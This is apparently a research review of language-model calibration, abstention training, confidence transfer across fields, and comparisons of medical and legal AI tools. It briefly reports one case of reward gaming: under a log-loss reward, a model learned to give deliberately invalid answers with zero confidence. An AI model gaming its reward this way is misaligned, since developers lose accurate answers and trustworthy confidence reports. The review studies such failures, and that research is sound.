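In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to say what information was missing instead of just "I don't know". They started with supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples from several fields, including medicine, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On unanswerable problems, the model earned 0.3 points for declining and another 0.7 for a correct explanation. On answerable problems, it earned 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a refusal.

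The penalty discourages the model from declining. If the model has a 50% chance of solving an answerable problem, declining earns a higher expected reward only when the model estimates the chance that the problem is unanswerable at above 60%, even if its explanation would be correct. Under Song and colleagues' reward, the threshold is 33%.

The next table gives results on about 2,900 questions from a range of fields. The last column, calculated from the published refusal rates, is d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of question.

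| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Answerable declined | Unanswerable declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | −0.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 1.0 |
| Both stages, no penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 1.3 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 1.3 |

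The original model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 was far more selective, and its explanation was correct for 55% of unanswerable questions. It declined to choose a diagnosis for a 67-year-old woman described as having worsening sight, but with no examination findings, because several causes were possible.

Abstain-R1 was still about 10 points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions. That version almost never declined, so Abstain-R1 probably refused some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. On answerable questions about well-known and obscure people, places and things, Abstain-R1's refusal rate rose only from 8.6% to 12.0%. This result is better evidence about factual questions than Song and colleagues provide, though Abstain-R1's supervised examples also covered factual subjects.

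The penalty has a drawback for a hospital because it encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. If the question has an answer, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1. The reward does encourage the model to notice when the question itself is missing information.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test set-up. With Liang and colleagues' prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 71% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions without extra training. In Song and colleagues' tests, where the same model had to decline with one exact phrase, its average refusal rate across the three sets was at most about 20% before extra training.

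### Better confidence alongside worse abstention

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families on trivia and multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is doubtful because the paper reports identical figures for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, which suggests a copying error.

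The other results still support the finding. On trivia questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although both answered about 72% correctly. When the researchers cut the passages in which the reasoning model explored alternatives or backtracked, its ECE rose to 0.161. Giving chat models three examples of such reasoning also improved their calibration, so the benefit seems to come from how a model works through a question.

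Reinforcement learning on mathematics can have the opposite effect. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off on DeepScaleR, the collection that Song and colleagues used. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error from overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They tested only mathematics at this stage, so the result doesn't show what happened to confidence in other fields. A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage a model to report doubt, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration has to be trained for separately.

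Abstention can get worse even where stated confidence improves, because abstention also depends on how training rewarded guesses and refusals. Suppose a model correctly estimates that its best answer has a 20% chance of being right. It may report a well-calibrated 20% when asked for its confidence, but still give the answer when asked only the question, because training gave such guesses an average of 0.2 points and refusals none.

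DeepSeek's models fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as the chat model DeepSeek-V3. In Liang and colleagues' main test, V3 declined 58.4% of unanswerable questions and 10.9% of answerable ones, while R1 declined 52.2% and 8.5%. The d′ was 1.4 for both models, so R1 distinguished unanswerable from answerable questions about as well as V3 but declined both kinds less often.

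The written reasoning contains more direct evidence. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly noted missing information, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. They trained it on a single problem that asked for the cost of a telephone call but left out the initial rate. The training target was the model's own behaviour when told to answer if it could and abstain otherwise. After ten updates, its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, with gains in history and science, while needless refusals rose from 0 to 3.2%. Training on the same problem with the rate restored had no such effect. Because one arithmetic problem can't teach a model to recognise gaps in history questions, the model must already have been able to detect many of them.

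### Current frontier models

Most of these experiments used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. For early evidence from commercial systems, Song and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which they say shows more confabulation in reasoning models. Both of those OpenAI models are now well over a year old.

Confabulation rates on AA-Omniscience vary widely among newer models, and Gemini 4 Argon's is very low. Developers of frontier models probably all use reinforcement learning extensively, so Argon's score suggests that a model can still decline to answer after such training. The scores can't show whether the training weakened abstention in any of these models, because they cover only the finished versions. The developers could find out by running the same test on versions saved before and after reinforcement learning.

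## Does training to report uncertainty carry over between fields?

Training a model to state its confidence accurately in one field usually makes it less overconfident in others. It less reliably teaches the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones in those fields. Varied training questions probably help with that, but the available experiments don't compare narrow and broad calibration training on equal terms. Most of them used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

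### Turning repeated answers into confidence targets

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on answers paired with confidence targets. Each target was how often answers with the same level of agreement across ten attempts had been correct in the past.

They also added random noise of up to 5 percentage points in either direction, because ten attempts allow only 11 possible agreement scores. With the noise, the trained GPT-4.1-mini used 81 different confidence values on trivia questions. Without it, the model used 12, but its calibration and discrimination were about the same.

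Each training example used the model's own most common answer, whether right or wrong. Accuracy therefore changed little in most tests, and the changes in ECE and AUROC mainly reflect how the model reported its confidence.

The training questions came from three sets:

- MMLU-Pro has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options.
- GSM8K has grade-school mathematics problems.
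- TriviaQA has short-answer trivia questions.

When GPT-4.1-mini was trained on each dataset separately, its expected calibration error (ECE) on new questions from that dataset fell to 0.05 for MMLU-Pro, 0.04 for GSM8K and 0.08 for TriviaQA.

The researchers then trained a version on all three sets and gave it three new tests. MetaMedQA is the medical exam with "I don't know" options, LegalBench covers legal reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The table shows each score before training, after training to rate single answers, and after training that also taught the model to compare two questions.

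| Test | Model | ECE: before / rating / both tasks | AUROC: before / rating / both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.23 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.79 |
| MetaMedQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 / 0.09 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.71 / 0.75 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.33 / 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.66 |
| LegalBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 / 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.60 / 0.64 / 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.10 / 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.76 |
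| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.63 |

Both models improved in medicine and law, though these fields weren't entirely new, because MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law.

On TruthfulQA, calibration got worse, although GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose. Calibration probably worsened because the training questions were hard for the models and the TruthfulQA questions were easy. GPT-4.1-mini got between 21% and 49% right on the test portions of the three training sets, partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which it always gave the same answer. Training therefore lowered its confidence. On TruthfulQA, which offered only two options, it was right 81% of the time before training, so its usual high confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

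### What one field can teach

Training on one set and testing on another gives a stricter test of transfer. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.52 → 0.62 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.78 |
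| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 |

ECE fell in every pairing. GSM8K is the narrowest of the three sets, yet training on it removed most of the calibration error on trivia and expert-level questions. Training on trivia carried over least well and also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. Llama's ECE also fell in all six pairings, but usually by less.

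GPT-4.1-mini did more than lower its confidence everywhere, though that alone could have produced much of the improvement, since all three sets were hard for it. Before training, it stated confidence of around 85% to 95% on nearly everything. After training on GSM8K alone, its average confidence was at most 25% on mathematics, where it got 21% right, and at least 41% on trivia, where it got 51% right. These limits follow from the ECE, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed it.

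The model had therefore learned, from arithmetic alone, to give trivia questions more confidence than mathematics problems. But its confidence was slightly worse than before training at distinguishing right trivia answers from wrong ones. A hospital could use such a model's average confidence to judge how much to trust it on a category of questions, but the training would not help the hospital choose which answers in that category to check.

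### Rating one answer and comparing two

In the comparison task, the model saw two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training GPT-4.1-mini on this task did not improve the confidence it stated for single answers, nor did training it to state confidence for single answers improve its comparisons. The same was true of Llama.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned separate routines for rating their confidence and for choosing between two questions. This may be partly because the models rated their confidence after answering but chose between two questions before answering either.

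Transfer between fields was also weaker in this task. The researchers scored each model on how often it picked the question on which its ten answers had agreed more, where guessing would score 0.5. For both models, training on one set raised the score on another by less than 0.01 on average. After training on all three sets, the score on the three new tests rose by an average of 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.13 for Llama.

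Training on both tasks together gave the best results in medicine and law (first table). The exception was Llama's comparison score, which averaged 0.66 on the new tests after joint training and 0.69 after training on comparisons alone.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to report its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

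reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Combining the accuracy reward with log loss, the other common proper scoring rule, can reward deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. In a small guessing game with this reward, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, which brought both its ECE and its accuracy to 0. The same reward did not cause this collapse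 on HotpotQA.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics. They removed some or all of the relevant passages from many HotpotQA questions, so the model often had reason to be unsure. They then tested each version on five or six question sets it had not been trained on, including trivia, science and common-sense questions.

| Training | ECE inside the field | ECE outside | AUROC inside | AUROC outside |
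|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate confidence model | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
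| RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after supervised fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Outside the training field, the ordinary right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, whereas RLCR roughly halved the original error. Expected calibration error (ECE) after RLCR was still 0.18 to 0.25, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error is often high in absolute terms.

Testing a model only in the field it was trained on can be misleading. After training on mathematics, the separate confidence model was good at telling correct mathematics answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.78), but it was close to guessing in other fields (0.55). The version of RLCR that began with supervised fine-tuning had the same AUROC on mathematics and did better than the confidence model in other fields. However, its accuracy outside mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

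Models trained with RLCR also write out their doubts before stating a confidence, but this accounts for only part of the benefit. Without that step, the HotpotQA version's ECE outside the field rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward still had an ECE of 0.39 when asked to write out its doubts.

Training on HotpotQA gave similar results for two other models. Outside the training field, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and AUROC rose by about 0.1 for each.

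### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence twice, once on seeing the problem and again after answering it. The target for the first number was the model's success rate across attempts at that problem, and the target for the second was whether that particular answer was right.

They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, only on mathematics problems, then tested the second confidence score on other subjects. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions so obscure that both models got only about 5% right. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the Brier score of a forecaster that always states the trained model's actual accuracy on that test.

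| Test | Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score after training | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 0.205 | 0.244 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
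| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 0.170 | 0.245 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.163 | 0.048 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

After training on mathematics, the 7B model's ECE on GPQA fell by more than three-quarters, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before, and a constant forecast of 38% would have had a slightly better Brier score. On trivia, both models did much better than a constant forecast. Both remained badly overconfident on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts.

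The mathematics figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers also used the mathematics test to choose which saved version of each model to report. They did not use the other tests to make that choice.

Finlay and colleagues also trained models with the two targets swapped. For the 7B model, swapping them barely changed ECE on mathematics (0.024, compared with 0.028 for the normal version). On SimpleQA, ECE was 0.529 for the swapped version and 0.296 for the normal one. The normal version was better calibrated on all three outside tests at both sizes, but testing the smaller model on mathematics alone would not have shown this advantage.

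In the same experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a right-or-wrong reward, raised both models' ECE on all three tests of other subjects. The 7B model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.419 to 0.609.

### Carrying over a correction instead

Developers can also correct a model's confidence without changing the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction fitted on one set of questions works on another. They measured agreement among 20 answers and adjusted it with Platt scaling, the two-number correction that also worked on patients' risk scores. Another model then rewrote the answer with phrases such as "probably" to match the corrected confidence. Three language models, in place of human readers, judged how confident the new wording sounded.

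The next table shows the average reduction in calibration error across five open models. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension. The last column shows how far average confidence exceeded accuracy on the set used for fitting.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA | Overconfidence on the fitting set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% | 18 points |
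| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% | 33 points |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% | 33 points |

Every correction helped on every set. The models were equally overconfident on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, and a correction fitted on either set worked about as well on the other. The MMLU correction helped less on those two sets because the models were less overconfident on MMLU. Yeh and colleagues explain that a correction transfers when the models err in the same direction on both sets.

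The MMLU column is less trustworthy. The starting error should be the same whichever correction is applied afterwards, but the published figures imply that it was 0.33 in the test of the TruthfulQA correction and 0.18 in the test of the SQuAD correction.

This study and the one by Steyvers and colleagues both used TruthfulQA, with opposite results. In the earlier experiment, the models chose between two options, were usually right and became less well calibrated after training. In this study, the models wrote their own answers, were right only 49% of the time and benefited from lower confidence. Both experiments tested the same kind of misconceptions, so the difficulty of the task mattered more than its subject.

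A correction based on subject can fail for a similar reason. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) compares corrections that group answers by topic, much like recalibrating each field separately, with corrections based on the model's written reasoning. When fitted on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, the topic-based correction reduced the error only from 0.294 to 0.272, while the reasoning-based one reduced it to 0.184. On another test, the topic-based correction raised the error from 0.382 to 0.468, while the reasoning-based one lowered it to 0.245. Signs of a shaky argument may vary less across subjects than accuracy does.

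### How much variety does the training need?

Forecasting provides varied training questions because news covers many subjects and later events reveal the answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn news articles into about 50,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained Qwen3-8B on these and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The model's calibration improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, none of which involves forecasting.

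The reward for the news questions is the RLCR formula plus an extra point for a right answer. Under the original formula, a model that gives an answer with a 10% chance of being right, and honestly reports that chance, earns only 0.01 on average, so the reward gives little incentive to attempt hard questions. The model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. With the extra point, the same 10% answer earns 0.11 on average, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point suits forecasting, where an unlikely guess can be useful, but a hospital might prefer the model that says "Unknown".

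Even with broad subject matter, training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions, so Chandak and colleagues included both kinds. This result and the lack of transfer between rating and comparing suggest that developers should vary the form of the task as well as its subject.

The best evidence for subject variety is that comparison training carried over better from three sets than from one. But the three-set version probably trained on about three times as many examples, and its tests differed from those of the single-set versions. A fair comparison would train every version on the same number of examples and test them all on the same new field.

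Current evidence suggests that training in one field can be enough to reduce overconfidence in others, provided the model is overconfident there too. Training on unanswerable mathematics problems also affected how often models declined factual questions. Narrow training improves discrimination in new fields less predictably, since the 7B model trained on mathematics improved somewhat on trivia but not on science. Developers who want better discrimination in new fields should probably train on several subjects and question formats, including easy questions as well as hard ones so that the model also learns when high confidence is justified.

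## When should one choose a specialist, a general model or both?

A specialist is the better choice when it is more accurate in its field and something stops it from answering questions it can't handle. A general model is often safer when questions range widely or when the available specialist answers every question it gets. Using both can work better than using either alone if there is a reliable way to decide which one should answer. Published comparisons of medical and legal products don't establish which kind is better, because their results conflict and they mostly measure the quality of answers rather than calibration.

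### The dispute over medical assistants

In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health, compared two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. They used three tests, one of which also included the AI summaries in Google's search results.

The first test was 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. The second was 500 tasks from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, graded by AI models. The third used 100 queries that NYU doctors had entered into the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written which answer. The scores come from *Medicine*, Dennstädt's article for the German technology site heise.

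| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models led on every test, though Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was three questions out of 500. The physicians' safety ratings showed no statistically significant differences, but in written comments the physicians often noted incomplete content and safety-relevant omissions in OpenEvidence's answers. None of the four ratings separates confabulation from other errors.

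UpToDate Expert AI refused 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, so its low average depends on how the physicians scored refusals. If every refusal received the lowest mark of 1, its answers to the other 81% of queries averaged about 3.68, as good as the general models' answers. If refusals received middling marks, its answers were worse than theirs. A hospital that would rather have no answer than a doubtful one needs separate scores for answers and refusals.

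OpenEvidence objected that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have seen the answers in training. That is a well-known weakness of public tests, but the company has sometimes treated exam scores as meaningful. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that it had earlier announced a perfect score on the licensing exam. In September 2026, its Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, according to Bruce (2026) in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

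Both companies also criticised HealthBench's grading. OpenEvidence cited an answer that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, said AI graders tend to favour models related to them. The journal's peer reviewers had raised a similar concern, and Oermann and colleagues added the 100 real queries in response.

Those queries were private, so no model could have memorised them. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not explained how they chose the queries, and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the company said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence declined. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as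 the journal required.

Two researchers outside the study, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, told Spichak that the real queries were its most compelling part. Ghassemi added that general models are more fluent and conversational, which may have raised the ratings physicians gave them.

### A study with the opposite result

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. This led to a preprint by Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, in which 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Each physician compared answers to questions in their own specialty.

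The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Length may explain part of GPT-5.5's poor result, because its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to prefer longer answers.

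OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. Feng and colleagues, who don't work for the company, planned the analysis in advance and kept the systems' names hidden while doing it. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among physicians without an account, which suggests that familiarity helped it somewhat.

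The studies probably disagree partly because they used different questions. Each study's real queries came from people who already used one kind of product, and doctors may learn to ask a tool the questions it handles well. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng and colleagues' study were far longer.

Grading may explain another part. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 14 points when physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions. In the earlier study, which used AI graders, it trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points, though the two studies used different scales and model versions.

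For a third study, *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built 100 cases from doctors' messages asking specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants. None of the questions came from either product. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. According to Palmer, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test.

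This is the strongest evidence for buying a clinical tool, because the cases came from ordinary practice and the researchers were independent of the companies. But it covers only advice on how to manage a patient, so a hospital that mainly wants a system to explain results or summarise research would need other evidence.

### Why these results aren't about training breadth

A finished product includes more than a trained model. OpenEvidence and its competitors search medical sources before they answer, and their developers write instructions, choose a layout and decide when the system should refuse. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the base models and training methods behind the clinical tools in Oermann's study are not public, so the model inside a specialist product could be a general one.

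UpToDate Expert AI's 19% refusal rate may therefore come from a rule about missing sources, so it is not evidence that medical training makes models cautious. Search alone doesn't explain the differences, because OpenEvidence still did better when Feng and colleagues let the general models search the web. Its choice of sources and its presentation may have mattered more. Matched pairs provide the best evidence about training itself, and they show no consistent calibration advantage for medical models.

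Citations and evidence grades also don't provide calibrated confidence. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence and confirmed none as fabricated, but they didn't test whether the cited articles supported the claims. In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which gives an answer a letter grade based on factors such as the design of the studies behind it. A well-designed trial may not apply to the patient, so a hospital should check whether answers with high grades are right more often.

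### What happened with legal research tools

Law has a longer record of specialist products marketed as solving confabulation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw, said its trusted content avoided the problem. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on just over 200 queries in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted a response as a confabulation if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

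The three legal tools confabulated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4, the general model in the comparison. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately. Westlaw's assistant was accurate on 42% and confabulated nearly twice as often as the other two tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of queries, either refusing or failing to cite proper support. It still confabulated on at least 17% of all queries, so more than two-fifths of its complete responses contained a confabulation.

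Some errors came from false premises. In one trial, a user asked Ask Practical Law AI about Justice Ginsburg's dissent from the US Supreme Court decision that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool's answer repeated the false premise and added further false details. In another trial query, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

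These products are now more than two years old. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three newer legal tools with ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for citing relevant and valid authorities. ChatGPT did better when a question depended on very recent information, because it searched the open web while legal tools often search only their own databases.

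Vals AI has a business relationship with at least one of the companies it tested and let companies withdraw before publication, which could make the published results look better than the market as a whole. General models still invent citations. The rate did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, according to research cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version from mid-2024. A lawyer choosing between these products in 2025 would have had more reason to prefer a legal tool for its citations than for its accuracy.

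### A rule for when to answer

To compare systems that abstain at different rates, a hospital must decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose it gives 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme with an 80% confidence target, so a system should answer only when it is more than 80% confident.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model with 90% stated confidence but 70% accuracy will answer and lose half a point per question on average.

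In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 questions are in the specialist's field and 100 are outside it. If the general model had to answer all 900 questions in the field, it would get 80% right, compared with the specialist's 85%.

| System | In the field: right / wrong | Outside: right / wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist that answers everything | 765 / 135 | 40 / 60 | 0 | 25 |
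| Calibrated general model | 630 / 70 | 45 / 5 | 250 | 375 |
| Calibrated specialist that refuses outside questions | 725 / 55 | 0 / 0 | 220 | 505 |

The specialist that answers every question gets the most right, 805, but has the lowest score. It gains 225 points in its field and loses 200 on the tenth of the questions that fall outside it.

The general model gives 130 fewer right answers but also 120 fewer wrong ones. Each avoided error is worth 4 points, so it gains 480 points from avoiding errors, far more than it loses from giving fewer right answers.

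In this example, the calibrated specialist improves on the first one more by withholding doubtful medical answers than by refusing questions outside medicine. Refusing the outside questions raises the score by 200 points, from 25 to 225. Withholding 120 doubtful answers adds another 280, because 80 of them would have been wrong and only 40 right.

The specialist that answers everything ranks first when errors carry no penalty, but the general model overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about 1.1 points per error.

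The choice also depends on the mix of questions. At the same success rates, the general model beats the calibrated specialist only if more than about 41% of the questions fall outside the field. A share that high is plausible. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions to OpenEvidence fell outside their own specialty, depending on the field. A cardiology model for cardiologists might face many questions outside its training, while a model that covers all of medicine would face far fewer.

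Abstaining can also be harmful. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of Wu and colleagues' cases. Scoring an abstention as 0 assumes that the doctor looks for the answer elsewhere. If each abstention scored −1 instead, a system should answer whenever it was more than 60% confident, and the three systems, unchanged, would score 25, 125 and 285.

By the same arithmetic, the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI would score about −3 per 100 queries and Westlaw's assistant about −90, counting incomplete responses as abstentions. A tool that refused every query would score 0. Magesh and colleagues designed their queries partly to find weaknesses, so both tools would probably score better in ordinary use.

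### Ways to combine the two

The simplest combination puts a scope detector in front of a specialist. The detector blocks questions it classifies as outside the specialist's field. It might be a small classifier trained on questions from inside and outside the field, or a general model given a description of the field.

Even an imperfect detector helps. Suppose one catches 90 of the 100 outside questions in the example but also blocks 5% of the medical ones. The specialist that answers everything would then score about 194 instead of 25. It would still trail the general model because it would still make about 128 errors on the remaining medical questions.

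A scope detector identifies the subject of a question but doesn't check whether the model can answer it. It will pass a question about the dose of a nonexistent drug because the question looks medical. It also has no good way to classify questions that span two fields, such as whether a hospital may treat an unconscious patient who had earlier refused blood. Using the specialist itself to detect out-of-scope questions is even riskier, because fine-tuned models can stay confident as their accuracy falls outside the training field.

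Routing sends each question to one of several models instead of blocking it. With a perfect router, the calibrated specialist would earn 505 points on the medical questions and the general model 25 on the others, 530 in total. But if the hospital's only specialist is the one that answers everything, perfect routing earns 225 + 25 = 250 points, fewer than the general model would earn alone. So adding a more accurate specialist can lower the score if its confidence is unreliable.

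A router can also fail by comparing confidence scores that mean different things. If the specialist gives a confidence of 95% but is right 70% of the time, while the general model gives 80% and is right 80% of the time, a router that picks the higher score will choose the answer less likely to be right. Developers would have to recalibrate both models on the same local questions before comparing their scores.

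Some doctors do the routing themselves. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. This approach doesn't require building a routing system, but the doctor must recognise which cases are difficult, which is hardest outside their own specialty.

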